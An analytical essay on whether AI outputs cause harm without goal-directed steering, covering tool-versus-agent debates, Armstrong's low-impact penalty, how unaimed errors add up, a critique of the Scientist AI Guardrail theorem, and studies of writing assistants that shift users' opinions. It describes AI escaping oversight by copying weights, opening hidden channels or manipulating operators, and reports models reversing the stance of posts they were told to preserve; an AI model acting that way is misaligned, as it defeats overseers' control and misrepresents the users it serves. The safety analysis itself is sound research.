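# Can AI outputs be dangerous when nothing is steering them?

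## The claim that only aimed influence is dangerous

Most of the worst scenarios in AI safety involve a system that pursues a goal, because a capable system with a bad goal will tend to work around obstacles people put in its way. Some researchers have therefore proposed question-answering software that has no goals and whose answers do not depend on what happens after someone reads them. The safety case for such designs rests on the intuitive claim that an AI system's influence on the world is dangerous only when something aims it.

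Suppose a pharmacy chain and a public library each run a chatbot, and both chatbots wrongly tell a user that two medicines are safe to take together. The pharmacy trained its chatbot on sales, which made answers that led to a purchase more frequent, and "yes" sells a second box. The library's chatbot learned from patient leaflets, one of which had a misprint. The user runs the same risk in both cases. But if the pharmacy began stocking a more expensive substitute, so that warnings sold more, further training would make its chatbot give more warnings, whether or not they were true. The library's chatbot would keep answering yes until someone corrected the leaflet. Correcting the leaflet would do much less for the pharmacy's customers, because training on sales would bring the wrong answer back and produce other profitable errors where nobody is looking.

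Because of that difference, many people in the field treat the pharmacy's chatbot as the real safety problem and the library's as ordinary quality control. *AGI isn't just a technology*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, says that something that decides to kill a person and plans it is hugely different from something that kills by accident or misuse.

A system steers, or exerts aimed influence, when it produces outputs because of the outcome they bring about, as the pharmacy's chatbot does, and would produce different ones if they served that outcome better. Undirected influence is an effect of a system's outputs on the world that played no part in why the system produced them. Even accurate outputs can have such effects, as when a correct storm forecast empties a beach and the ice-cream seller loses a day's income. Systematic bias is an error or lean that points the same way across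 many outputs, whether or not anyone wanted it. If the library's leaflets were all thirty years old, written before doctors knew about many drug interactions, its chatbot would lean towards reassurance in thousands of answers without steering anyone.

### Tool AI

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made an early and much-discussed version of the claim in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, his 2012 critique of a research organisation that worked on the dangers of advanced AI. In his second objection, which a LessWrong user reposted for separate discussion as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, he argued that the institute seemed to neglect a potentially important distinction between "tool" and "agent" AI. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which plans routes far better than he could but has no "utility" that it seeks to maximise.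 It displays a route, and a person decides whether to drive it.

Google Maps searches for the best route, but this isn't steering, because it doesn't choose what to report for the effect on the driver. Karnofsky had earlier sketched a tool of this kind in a few lines of pseudocode, in an exchange with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. The program goes through all possible actions, predicts the outcome of each, scores that outcome with a function built from the user's request, and reports the action with the highest score. It ranks actions by their outcomes, but it doesn't rank its own reports. Suppose a driver is always late, and an exaggerated journey time would get her to leave earlier. A system that steered towards her arriving on time would exaggerate. Karnofsky's tool would print its actual estimate, because its calculation doesn't include the effect of printing it. The tool can still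 have undirected influence, for example by causing a traffic jam when it sends ten thousand drivers down one side street.

The institute first responded that Karnofsky was wrong about tools but that it had not yet answered him in clear argumentative writing. Eliezer Yudkowsky, its best-known researcher, then reclassified the proposal in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* as a "non-self-modifying planning Oracle", an oracle being an AI that only answers questions. The institute's side held that such a system has its own safety concerns. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern argued instead that systems confined to computation will be less intelligent, less efficient and less economically valuable than systems that act, so tools will lose out to agents. He may well be right, and the spread of AI agents since then supports his view. But his argument is about whether tools will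 stay tools, and it barely addresses how much harm a tool could do while it remained one.

### The hurricane argument

An exchange on LessWrong in February 2012 came closer to that question. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, had posted *The mathematics of reduced impact* (2012), in which he looked for a way to keep an AI's effects small even when its goal was a bad one. In his set-up, a "master" AI writes the code for a second AI, the "disciple", and sends it down a wire. A random event X usually lets the code through (X = 1) and occasionally erases it (X = 0). The master is to achieve some modest goal, such as making up to a thousand paper clips, while keeping down a penalty for changing the world. To compute the penalty, it sorts possible futures into groups W that look alike on a huge list of measurements, from each country's GDP to ticket prices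 for travelling circuses, and adds up

|P(W given X = 1) − P(W given X = 0)|

over all the groups. If the disciple's existence barely alters how likely each group is, the penalty is small.

Armstrong's guiding thought was that when an AI has little impact, its motives hardly matter. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2017) later developed this idea as a safeguard that should hold even for an AI with a dangerous goal. Those who claim that only aimed influence is dangerous reason in the opposite direction. They infer from the absence of a motive that the impact will be small, or at least harmless, and nothing in Armstrong's reasoning supports that inference.

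In the comments under the post, Yudkowsky objected that an AI with such a penalty would exert enormous power to cancel out butterfly effects, the large consequences that can grow from tiny disturbances in a chaotic system. Armstrong had observed that a different plant in his back garden would change the positions of the atoms in the sun within eight minutes. By that standard, every output of every machine changes almost everything. Yudkowsky gave the example of an oracle that correctly answers a mathematical question. Reading the answer makes the user sneeze, and the sneeze prevents a hurricane that would have destroyed Florida.

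Paul Christiano replied to Armstrong that such effects cancel out. He suggested thinking of the hurricane as the XOR of a million events, so that the hurricane happens if an odd number of those events happen. Changing any one event flips the result, but if even one of the others is a fair coin toss, the probability of a hurricane is 50% both before and after the change. To change the probability, Christiano wrote, "you have to exert a very special influence". A commenter called wedrifid answered that the universe has only one actual state, in which the sneeze really does decide whether the hurricane comes, and that the "background probability" exists only in someone's ignorance. Both points are sound. The sneeze may well cause the particular storm, but that doesn't help anyone judge in advance whether sneezing is dangerous, because a sneeze is as likely to prevent a storm as to cause one.

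They also disagreed about how much knowledge an AI would need to exploit the chaos deliberately. Wedrifid pointed out that having any information about each of the other events makes the result somewhat predictable. Christiano answered that this predictability falls exponentially as the number of uncertain events grows. A simple calculation supports him. An AI that is 90% sure of each of 20 other events can predict the hurricane correctly about 50.6% of the time. With 100 such events, its advantage over a coin toss is about one part in ten billion. So even a system trying to aim a hurricane would usually fail, and a system with no aim would only change which storms occur.

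Wedrifid's better reply did not depend on the weather. Suppose someone asks an oracle whether a certain program ever halts, and the true answer is yes. The program is built so that this answer proves a theorem, the theorem solves a problem in applied physics, and the physics leads to a new energy technology. The oracle's truthful answer has then changed the economy in a way that a good forecaster could have predicted. In wedrifid's story, the oracle foresees this and, under orders to minimise change, does something drastic. Without those orders, the answer would still have a large, undirected influence. Yudkowsky congratulated wedrifid and held that a single predictable side effect was enough to defeat the hope that such effects always cancel out. Christiano's proposed penalty covered only the first hour. The oracle would sit in a sealed box, its operators would destroy everything in the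 box except the answer after thirty minutes, and they would read the answer only when the hour was over. He had never claimed that reading it was harmless, and he accepted that once somebody does, "the AI has a large effect on the world".

The hurricane argument holds only for outcomes that depend on something like whether a count is odd or even, where small pushes lose their direction and even a consistent lean disappears in the mixing. Elections, market prices and public opinion depend on how many people go each way, so a push in one direction moves the total in that direction.

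### When errors cancel

Unaimed errors can also cancel when added together, but only under certain conditions. Suppose 10 million people consult a chatbot before choosing between options A and B, and 1% of them, 100,000 people, switch as a result. Counting each switch to A as +1 and each switch to B as −1, the expected total is zero if the switches are independent and equally likely to go either way. Each switch has a variance of 1, so the total has a variance of 100,000 and a standard deviation of about 316, which is the typical size of the net shift. If every switch goes towards A, the net shift is 100,000.

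The cases in between matter more, since hardly anyone expects a chatbot to push everybody the same way. If a share p of n switches goes towards A, the expected net shift towards A is n(2p − 1), which grows in proportion to n, while the typical random shift grows only with √n. With 100,000 switches, a split of 50.16% to 49.84% makes the two shifts about equal, and with more switches an even smaller lean is enough.

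OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, roughly one person in seven worldwide. If 1% of them changed their minds on some question, that would be 12 million people. The 1% is illustrative, and no single question reaches every user.

| Share of switches towards A | Net shift among 100,000 switches | Net shift among 12 million switches |
|---|---|---|
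| 50% | about 316, either way | about 3,460, either way |
| 51% | 2,000 | 240,000 |
| 60% | 20,000 | 2.4 million |
| 100% | 100,000 | 12 million |

Also, when errors cancel out, only the total is corrected. Opposite errors offset each other in the result of a two-way vote, but they mostly don't in medicine or in advice about debts. If a chatbot tells one patient to take too much of a drug and another to take too little, the average dose is right, but both patients are worse off.

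The figure of 316 depends on three assumptions, and the claim that only aimed influence is dangerous can fail if any of them is false. The first is that the errors have no systematic bias. If they do, they add up, whether or not anyone intended the bias. The second is that every switch matters equally. Harm often has a fat tail, meaning that a few extreme events make up much of the total, and one wrong output shown to the wrong official could outweigh millions of trivial ones. The third is that the switches are independent. Ten million people who ask the same model share its mistakes, and so do people who ask different models with correlated errors, meaning that the models tend to err on the same cases. In the extreme case, all 100,000 people switch in the same direction on each question where the model errs. An audit over hundreds of questions could still find no bias, because the model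 may be as likely to err towards A as towards B.

### Two versions of the claim

The claim that only aimed influence is dangerous can mean two things. The broader version is that there is no harm without aim, which is hard to believe once stated plainly. In the example of the library's chatbot and its misprint, a single sick patient is enough to refute it. Few researchers would defend this version in those words, though calling tools simply "safe" can suggest it.

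"No catastrophe without aim" is much more defensible. On this view, unaimed errors can hurt people, perhaps a great many, but they don't produce disasters too large or too sudden to repair afterwards. Accidents can be catastrophic, so the claim would still be false if it meant that such disasters are impossible. Its defenders need to argue that they are improbable, because without something steering towards it, a catastrophe takes a run of coincidences too unlikely to worry about. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues argue along these lines for Scientist AI, their proposed design built around a system trained to estimate probabilities and not to pursue outcomes.

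The two versions of the claim require different evidence. An experiment in which a biased writing assistant shifts its users' opinions by a few points counts against "no harm without aim", if the shift is harmful at all. To count against "no catastrophe without aim", it needs a further argument that such shifts accumulate faster than people notice and correct them. A false alarm that nearly starts a war may injure nobody, but it is evidence that a catastrophe can come close with nothing aiming at it.

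## The Scientist AI argument that accidental catastrophe is improbable

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed argument that AI won't cause a catastrophe unless something aims it at one, and they include a theorem. Their paper, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, tried to show that a certain kind of training is very unlikely to produce a dangerous question-answering system, even by accident. They released it in June and revised it in July. Many of them work at LawZero, the research organisation developing Scientist AI, where Bengio is scientific director. In an interview with the careers non-profit 80,000 Hours, Bengio said that "if we can bake honesty into AI, we can get safety".

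The Scientist AI paper warns about implicit agency, meaning goal-directed behaviour that no designer specified. It identifies two sources. A model that learns to imitate human writing may pick up the drives of the people who wrote it, such as self-preservation. And training on human ratings rewards answers for their effect on the raters, much as the pharmacy's chatbot learned from its effect on customers.

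### The Predictor, the Guardrail and the training

The Predictor takes a statement y and some context x, and returns Q(y | x), its estimate of the probability that y is true given x. The statement might be "it rains in Montreal on 1 January 2030" or "this drug damages the liver". Training pushes Q towards the Bayesian posterior, P_n(y | x). Computing this posterior means starting with a prior that gives some probability to every causal explanation of the world that the system can express, and more to the shorter ones, then updating those probabilities on a fixed dataset of n records. No computer could do this exactly, so the Predictor only approximates the result.

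In the Scientist AI argument, a Predictor is honest if its answers depend on the prior, the data and the class of models it can use, and not at all on their consequences. An honest Predictor can still be wrong, because the posterior can be wrong when data are scarce.

The dataset must first be prepared, because ordinary training text presents false claims in the same way as true ones. Bengio and colleagues want software to rewrite every record either as a direct observation or as something that a named source said at a certain time, a process they call contextualization. *The Scientist AI*, LawZero's non-technical account of the design by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, gives the example of an internet flooded with the statement that the Earth is flat. An ordinary model would come to repeat the statement, whereas a model trained on contextualized records would only learn more about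 the people who write such things. Contextualization would also help the library's chatbot, since the misprint would enter the data as one leaflet's claim, which other evidence could outweigh. So far, Bengio and colleagues have specified what contextualization must achieve but have not supplied an algorithm for it.

Between the Predictor and the user stands the Guardrail. The designers name a harmful event H. Before releasing an answer, the system gets two estimates from the Predictor: how likely H is if the answer goes out, and how likely it is if the answer doesn't. It compares them on the log-odds scale, where logit p = ln(p / (1 − p)):

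Δ = logit Q(H if released) − logit Q(H if withheld)

If Δ reaches a threshold α, the Guardrail withholds the answer from the user. Suppose the Predictor puts the chance of H at 1 in 10,000 without the answer and 2 in 10,000 with it. Then Δ is about 0.69, and a Guardrail with α = 0.1 withholds the answer. But if the Predictor wrongly puts the chance at 1 in 10,000 either way, Δ is zero and the Guardrail releases the answer. The check depends on the accuracy of the Predictor's estimates of harm, so the safety argument is mostly about errors in those estimates.

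Consequence-invariant training is the part of the design that rules out the pharmacy example. Developers may never reward, penalise or select a Predictor based on the effects of its deployed answers. This forbids reinforcement learning on what happens in the world after an answer, as well as subtler feedback, such as releasing ten versions and keeping the one whose forecasts did best in use. The Predictor still learns to forecast consequences, including those of its own answers, because the Guardrail needs such forecasts. If people record what an answer led to, a later training run can include that record as one more observation to explain.

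The formal definition uses a symmetry between two futures that the prior treats as equally probable given the same past. If those futures are swapped, a consequence-invariant training process must treat a Predictor and its swapped counterpart exactly alike, so it can't favour a Predictor for bringing about one future rather than the other. Bengio and colleagues concede that this is a strong requirement and that it's hard to certify by watching how a system behaves. They call a Predictor trained this way "disinterested" and carefully say that it "is given no stake" in which outcomes its predictions bring about. The theorem still has to address the Predictor's outputs, since this requirement applies to its training.

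### From many errors to a small probability

A Predictor with no incentive to do harm might still, by chance, make errors that allow a catastrophe. The argument that this is improbable has three steps.

The argument covers only harmful events that a single mistaken prediction is unlikely to cause. One example is the system escaping human oversight, for instance by copying its weights to an outside server or persuading its operators to disable monitoring. With the Guardrail in place, the Predictor would have to underestimate the harm at many points, or by a very large amount, and the underestimates would have to fit together.

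The next step in the argument is that very few Predictors with a given training loss are wrong in just the places and directions that keep a harmful plan going. The training loss J(Q) measures how far a Predictor's answers are from the posterior overall, and the argument sorts all possible Predictors into narrow bands of nearly equal loss. Predictors in the same band are about equally wrong, but about different things. One may be very inaccurate about medieval trade and another about the weather in Peru.

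The last step concerns training, which could in principle make those few Predictors more common. Training moves Predictors towards lower loss, and it may favour some over others within a band. But training gets no signal about which Predictors would cause H. It could favour the dangerous ones only if they happened to correlate with something that does affect training, such as the size of the gradients used to adjust the network.

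Together the steps give a bound:

P(training yields a dangerous Predictor) ≤ C_bad × R_shell

A Predictor counts as dangerous if its guarded answers, over the whole deployment, raise the log-odds of H by more than A_safe, a limit the designers choose. R_shell is the largest fraction of dangerous Predictors in any band, measured among randomly initialised Predictors before training. C_bad is the largest factor by which training can multiply the fraction in any band. As an invented example, if at most one in a billion Predictors in each band is dangerous before training, and training makes dangerous ones at most a thousand times more common, the probability that the trained Predictor is dangerous is at most one in a million.

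The proof takes only a few lines, because a limit that holds in every band also holds for any mixture of bands. The result applies at every moment of training, which matters because developers always stop before training fully succeeds, and a Predictor that would be safe after full success might pass through dangerous states on the way.

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem is simple algebra once one grants that C_bad is limited. The conclusion depends on how small the two factors are, and nobody can compute either directly. They propose testing R_shell by sampling many Predictors, searching for dangerous ones within narrow bands of loss, and rejecting the claim of rarity if they turn up often. Failing to find any wouldn't prove that they are rare. If one trained Predictor in 1,000 were dangerous, testers who could always recognise it would need about 3,000 independent training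 runs for a 95% chance of finding one.

### Why the authors expect dangerous Predictors to be rare

The argument for expecting a tiny R_shell uses geometry in many dimensions, with each possible query as a dimension and a Predictor's errors as an arrow in that space. If the harm depends on m of the d dimensions and the arrow points in a random direction, then on average a share m/d of its squared length lies in those m dimensions, and large departures from that average are extremely rare. With a million dimensions, of which 10,000 matter for the harm, the average share is 1%. A formula in the paper's appendix puts the chance of a share of 2% or more below 10⁻⁸⁴⁹.

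That formula assumes that all directions are equally likely. The authors' general version doesn't, and they warn that the rarity "can collapse" if harmful errors line up with directions in which a Predictor can vary widely at little cost in training loss. Their refined bound for a single band is

exp(K + K′ + ln N − dΨ)

where dΨ is the rarity that the geometry supplies and the other terms work against it. N counts the different patterns of error that would cause the harm. K′ measures how far random initialisation already favours those patterns, and K how far training might happen to home in on them. The authors expect K and ln N to grow only with m, the number of errors that the harm needs, while dΨ grows with the number of possible queries, which is astronomically larger.

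They offer this as an expectation, and it doesn't hold everywhere. In the example with a million dimensions, the exponent is about 0.2 for each of the 10,000 harmful dimensions. It would hardly change if there were a billion dimensions in all and danger still meant twice the average share. The exponent would then be of the same order as K and ln N, which could cancel it. For dΨ to be much larger than those terms, a dangerous Predictor must concentrate its errors in the harmful dimensions far more than the average one does. That is plausible late in training, when little error remains, and less plausible early on.

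### Ten thousand errors, or one

Bengio and colleagues give a sense of scale with a mental-health chatbot whose replies a Scientist AI Guardrail checks. The harm H is severe damage to the mental health of a number of initially healthy users. They suppose that this takes a long period of gradual influence, with 100 safety-critical turns in the conversations of each of 100 users, and that on every one of those turns the Guardrail wrongly accepts the chatbot's reply. If 1% of the Predictors in a band make any given error, and the errors are independent, the fraction that make all of them is

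0.01^(100 × 100) = (10⁻²)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ = 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰

With a fraction that small, C_bad hardly matters. Training could make such Predictors 10¹⁰⁰ times more common and the product would still be 10⁻¹⁹⁹⁰⁰.

The fraction is that small almost entirely because of the assumption that the errors are independent. But the same Predictor makes all of them, and a hundred users of a mental-health chatbot will say many similar things. If the Predictor misjudges a reply to one anxious student, it will probably misjudge nearly the same reply to the next. If the 100 users' conversations are so alike that an error in one is an error in all, only 100 independent errors remain, and the fraction rises to 10⁻²⁰⁰. If the turns in a conversation also fall into ten kinds, with one error for each kind, it is 10⁻²⁰. If there is only one kind of error, it is 1 in 100.

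A variation on the example, which is an illustration and not the authors' own, makes the shared cause explicit. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the Predictor has one particular flaw. It might, for instance, judge each reply on its own and so miss harm that builds up over weeks. With the flaw, every one of the 10,000 errors is nearly certain. Without it, the errors are independent as before. Then

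P(all errors) ≈ 0.001 × 1 + 0.999 × 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.001

The chance of any single error rises only from 1% to about 1.1%, so testing many Predictors on one turn at a time would show almost no difference between the two cases. If we know only that each error has a probability of 1%, the probability that they all occur together can be anything from zero to 1%.

"Nearly certain" has to be very near indeed if the harm requires every single error. But gradual damage to a person's mental health is unlikely to depend on every message getting through. If 9,000 of the 10,000 are enough, the result depends much less on how reliably the flaw produces errors:

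| Assumption about the errors | All 10,000 occur | At least 9,000 occur |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, 1% each | 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰ | below 10⁻¹⁶⁵⁰⁰ |
| 1 in 1,000 chance of a shared flaw, then 99.99% each | about 1 in 2,700 | about 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 chance of a shared flaw, then 99% each | about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁷ | about 1 in 1,000 |

The 1 in 1,000 figure is invented, and nothing here suggests that a real Predictor would be that likely to have such a flaw. The chance of harm would also be lower, because a Guardrail that misses harmful replies does damage only if the chatbot produces them. Still, the probability of a catastrophe depends far more on the number of separate causes behind the errors than on the number of errors it needs.

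Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this. They call their figure the result of an "unstructured independence heuristic" and the 1% merely illustrative, and they point out that the theorem doesn't assume independence. R_shell is defined as the actual fraction of Predictors that make the whole pattern of errors, for whatever reason. In the appendix, m is the "effective number of independent harm-relevant deviations", which would be close to one in the shared-flaw case. So a shared flaw wouldn't refute the theorem, but it would make R_shell at least about 1 in 1,000 in the band where the flaw was that common. A bound that high offers little reassurance when the harm is a catastrophe.

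### Whether training would remove a shared flaw

A better reply than the theorem itself is that training should expose a broad flaw more easily than small, scattered errors. The loss J(Q) combines a Predictor's disagreements with the posterior across many queries, and the Scientist AI argument requires questions about harm to carry at least a fixed share of the weight. A Predictor that underestimated harm everywhere would do badly on all those questions, and training would push it towards a band with lower loss. The argument about meaning is similar. If the Predictor had drifted into a reading of "harm" that left out slow damage, its answers would tend to conflict across paraphrases or with the implications of other statements, and the training objective penalises such conflicts.

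How well this works depends on how much the flaw adds to the training loss. Suppose questions about harm carry 1% of the training weight, and questions about slow damage in supportive conversations make up one ten-thousandth of that. A Predictor could get every question about slow damage wrong, and those errors would have a weight of only one in a million in its average loss. Training would have to become very precise before it favoured a Predictor without the flaw, unless what the Predictor learned from other questions happened to correct it.

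The design can also make errors correlated. The authors expect the Predictor to explain many records through a few shared causal mechanisms, because that is the most economical way to fit the data. A false belief about one mechanism then affects every answer that relies on it. Such a belief needn't produce contradictions. A doctor who is sincerely mistaken about how depression develops gives consistent answers without the effort a liar needs to keep a false story consistent.

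Training cannot correct a flaw that comes from the dataset, because the loss measures distance from the posterior. If the records contain no trace of some hazard, the posterior may underestimate it, and a perfect Predictor would reproduce that underestimate at zero loss. The theorem wouldn't count that Predictor as dangerous either, because the authors define danger by the probability the posterior assigns to H, not by how often H would actually happen. They state that their guarantee is relative to the posterior, and that their theorems don't establish whether the posterior accounts for the relevant hazards.

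The Scientist AI proposal has a partial remedy. When the data leave a hazard uncertain, an accurate posterior reflects that uncertainty, and the Guardrail should then withhold more outputs. This might work well for the library's thirty-year-old leaflets, because the records would include their dates and the Predictor could learn from other evidence that old leaflets miss drug interactions. It would work less well for a hazard that nobody has written about yet.

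### Assumptions about the data and the honest target

Bengio and colleagues assume that the prior and the dataset are neutral, meaning that nobody has arranged them so that the resulting Predictor will cause some particular effect. They think such an arrangement would be difficult to make on purpose and very unlikely to arise by accident. They are probably right, but a prior and dataset that are neutral in this sense can still be strongly skewed. The library's leaflets, for example, reassure patients even though no one chose them for that purpose. Fornasiere and colleagues write that a highly intelligent system with vast means of acting but no goals "has no reason to use those affordances in any particular direction". Even if it has no such reason, its outputs can still favor one direction because its data do.

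The Scientist AI argument also assumes that the honest target is itself safe behind the Guardrail. The threshold α applies to each answer separately, but the limit A_safe applies to the whole deployment, and the paper notes that many individually acceptable answers could add up to a larger effect. Suppose α is 0.001 and each of 10,000 answers raises the log-odds of H by 0.0005. The Guardrail releases them all. If the increases simply add, the log-odds rise by 5, and a harm that had a probability of 1 in 10,000 now has a probability of about 1.5%. This could happen even if every answer were true. The paper suggests dividing a fixed risk budget among the answers but leaves the details to future work. Until those are worked out, a developer has to check or assume, for each harm, that the total stays within the limit.

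Fornasiere and colleagues raise the same worry about existing AI systems in a footnote. They mention the influence of recommendation algorithms on public discourse, and add that in ecology rapid disturbances can be catastrophic even when each change looks minor.

Two further limits come from how the Guardrail works. It checks only for the harm its designers named, so a slow shift in public opinion would pass unless they had listed it and decided how large a shift counts as harm. It also treats withholding an answer as the cautious choice, but according to the paper, settings where silence carries its own risks need a separate analysis. Medical advice is an obvious example.

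### Which undirected harms remain

Bengio and colleagues exclude some undirected harms from their safety argument. It does not cover "honest but uncoordinated mistakes" that result from too little data or computing power, or deployments in which several Predictors interact. They consider only harms that require many errors or very large ones, so the argument also doesn't cover a disaster that follows from one ordinary wrong answer. They exclude misuse as well, but in that case a person directs the harm.

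The phrase "honest but uncoordinated" does not clearly cover honest mistakes that share a cause. If 10,000 mistakes have a single cause, they all err in the same direction, as if someone had coordinated them. If they are departures from the posterior, R_shell includes them, and they are a problem to the extent that R_shell is larger than hoped. If the posterior itself contains the mistake, the theorem does not cover them.

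Other safeguards could catch some of these failures. In *AI SAFETY*, a paper that followed a series of incidents with AI agents, Lu and Bengio (2026) propose supplementing the Predictor with "heterogeneous and partially independent controls". Their wider design also includes conventional software checks and human approval. In the basic design, the Predictor both gives the answer and estimates the harm of giving it, so one misconception can make both wrong. An outside check helps to the extent that it doesn't share the misconception.

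The argument for Scientist AI is most convincing for harms that require many different errors that fit together. To let a system escape human oversight, the Predictor would have to misjudge the copying of its weights, the opening of a hidden channel and the manipulation of its operators. A general belief that AI systems are harmless might cause all three errors, but something would still have to attempt the escape, and nothing in the Predictor's training rewards an attempt. For such harms, the absence of a steering signal is a good reason to think an accident improbable, though nobody can say how improbable. The argument is much weaker for the same error repeated across many users, or for accurate answers whose small effects add up, because these harms don't need a coincidence and can result from one gap in the data or one consistent lean.

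## Writing assistants that lean one way

Someone who asks an AI model to polish a post wants better wording and the same opinion. If the model also changes the opinion, and does so in the same direction for most users, it has a lean that nobody asked for. Even a slight lean could matter, because hundreds of millions of people use AI to help them write, according to *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026).

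Of two other studies from 2026, one measured how far ordinary models shift the opinions in a text when told not to. The other measured how far people's own opinions move when they write with an assistant that researchers had biased on purpose. No experiment has yet combined the two by tracking the opinions of people who use an ordinary assistant.

### Leans that nobody requested

In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) collected human-written texts on 13 contested topics. Some were single sentences from the web, arguing for or against things like nuclear energy and school uniforms. Others were old Twitter posts about subjects such as feminism, atheism and Donald Trump. Nine models from the Llama, GPT, Gemma, Ministral and Qwen families turned the sentences into social media posts and improved the Twitter posts. Every model was instructed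 to keep "the user's voice and meaning".

Software then gave each text a score from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour) by comparing it with labelled texts. It agreed with the labels for about 87% of the Twitter posts and 90% of the web sentences. The bias on a topic is the average change in score from the original text to the rewritten one. It is zero if rewriting leaves the scores unchanged, or if mistakes in the two directions cancel out.

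Gemma 3 12B, one of Google's smaller models, had a bias on all six Twitter topics. It made posts more favourable to abortion, feminism, acknowledging climate change, Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump, and less favourable to atheism. The other models showed broadly the same pattern, apart from a few combinations of model and topic where the bias was too small to distinguish from chance.

These results exclude rewrites that reversed a post's position, since few users would publish the opposite of what they meant. But reversals happened often enough to be informative. One Twitter user mocked the alarm about ice cracking in summer and added a hashtag calling climate change a hoax. Ministral's "improved" version reported new research on thinning Arctic ice and ended with #ClimateAction. The table gives the lowest and highest reversal rates among the nine models.

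| Topic | From "against" to "in favour" | From "in favour" to "against" |
|---|---|---|
| Feminism | 17–61% | 0.3–4% |
| Acknowledging climate change | 15–57% | 0.6–6% |
| Gun control | 15–37% | 0.2–3% |
| Nuclear energy | 9–29% | 0.2–2% |
| Death penalty | 0.3–2% | 11–23% |
| Atheism | 1–4% | 2–19% |
| Donald Trump | 4–12% | 3–10% |

The row for Trump looks roughly like scattered error, with similar numbers of reversals each way. On feminism, gun control and the death penalty, all nine models reversed far more texts in one direction than in the other. Tsirtsis and colleagues suggest that the model families resemble each other because their developers trained them on much of the same internet text. One exception was GPT-5.6 Luna, the only proprietary model of the nine, which turned slightly more posts towards atheism than away from it.

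Asking a model for its opinion is an unreliable way to find out which way its editing leans. The opinions that models gave on a topic correlated only moderately with the bias in their editing (r = 0.41). For example, the models wrote favorably about atheism when asked for a statement on it, but tended to weaken posts that supported it when editing.

The study's weak point is that software did all the scoring. As a check, Tsirtsis and colleagues told Gemma to support conservative or liberal views, to varying degrees, and the scores moved as expected. This is good evidence that the scores respond to a real slant, but it doesn't establish that an editor with no slant would score zero, because something in the style of AI writing could raise or lower the scores by itself.

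Style may also be part of the cause. Röttger and colleagues found that AI assistance made writers seem friendlier and more optimistic to human readers, with less anger and disgust. If many of the posts against feminism were angry, an editor that removed the anger might also remove much of the opposition. This would also help to explain how the same model could favour both Clinton and Trump. This is only a guess, but if it is right, a preference for pleasant prose could shift political opinions even without a political preference.

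A lean can also be towards the truth, as when a writing assistant moves posts towards acknowledging climate change. The assistant still misrepresents the person who wrote the post, and it would be just as unfaithful on a topic where the popular view was wrong.

### One guideline in a prompt

Tsirtsis and colleagues could not trace Gemma's lean on feminism to a single source. They had more success with the "Explain this post" feature on X (formerly Twitter). When a user selects it, the AI model Grok writes a few bullet points of context, following a prompt that X has published.

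The researchers ran 39 pro-choice and 39 pro-life posts through that prompt five times each and had another AI model classify the 1,170 resulting claims. For pro-choice posts, 35% of Grok's claims supported the post's position and 10% opposed it, compared with more than half and 4% for pro-life posts. After adjusting for repeated measurements, Tsirtsis and colleagues estimated that Grok was 24 percentage points more likely to support a pro-life post than a pro-choice one, with a plausible range of 9 to 38 points.

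The prompt has four guidelines for a good answer, and the researchers removed each in turn. Under one of them, Grok should provide "truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives if necessary", while remaining objective. ("Based" is internet slang for saying what one thinks without caring who disapproves.) Adding this guideline to the other three widened the gap by about 20 points, and without it there was no clear bias. The sample was small and contained only 2016 posts about abortion, so the result may not hold for the feature as a whole.

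The guideline doesn't mention abortion. Its author may have wanted livelier answers and never thought about abortion, or may have expected the effect and welcomed it. Grok's answers don't show which. It is a separate question whether leaving the line in place after the audit would count as steering. Either way, a general instruction about tone had a one-sided effect on answers about abortion for everyone who used the feature.

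The audit also supports the view that unaimed errors can be fixed, because deleting one sentence would apparently remove most of the bias. But someone had to look for the bias first, and Tsirtsis and colleagues doubt that European law would require anyone to do so. The EU's AI Act treats a system as high-risk if it is "intended to be used for influencing the outcome of an election", among other cases. That provision covers only intended influence, so it would not cover an editor that shifts political posts as a side effect. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess their effects on civic discourse, but the researchers think it is unclear whether judges would count biased editing as a systemic risk.

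### How a small lean grows

A single edit may move a post only slightly, but people form their views partly by reading other people's posts, and the assistant then edits the posts they write themselves. To study this loop, Tsirtsis and colleagues extended a model of social influence that the sociologist Noah Friedkin and the mathematician Eugene Johnsen published in 1990.

Each person starts with an initial view between 0 and 1. In every round, a person's new view is

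λ × (initial view) + (1 − λ) × (average of neighbours' views, as altered by the AI)

where λ is the weight people keep on their initial view, or their stubbornness. The average gives more weight to neighbours with more influence. In the simplest version of the model, the AI turns a view x into

f(x) = m x + (1 − m) ν

where ν is the AI's neutral point, the only view it leaves unchanged. It pulls every other view towards ν, more strongly when m is smaller. Tsirtsis and colleagues compare the AI to an "invisible neighbor" whose opinion never changes and who influences everybody.

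In an invented example, everyone starts at 0.5, with λ = 0.2, m = 0.9 and ν = 0.8. The AI edits a post at 0.5 to 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.53. After reading their neighbours' edited posts, people hold a view of 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.53 = 0.524. They write new posts from that view, the AI raises those to about 0.552, and reading them moves everyone to about 0.541.

Each step is 72% as large as the one before, so the process slows down and stops. It stops at the view that reproduces itself:

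x = 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × (0.9x + 0.08), which gives x = 0.164 / 0.28 ≈ 0.586

The long-run shift of 0.086 is almost three times the shift from a single pass. Without the AI, the average would have stayed at 0.5.

The shift grows because the AI has already influenced the people whose posts it edits, and it keeps pushing their posts in the same direction. Errors in different directions wouldn't grow like this because they would nearly cancel when averaged over many neighbours' posts, like the coin-toss switches between options A and B.

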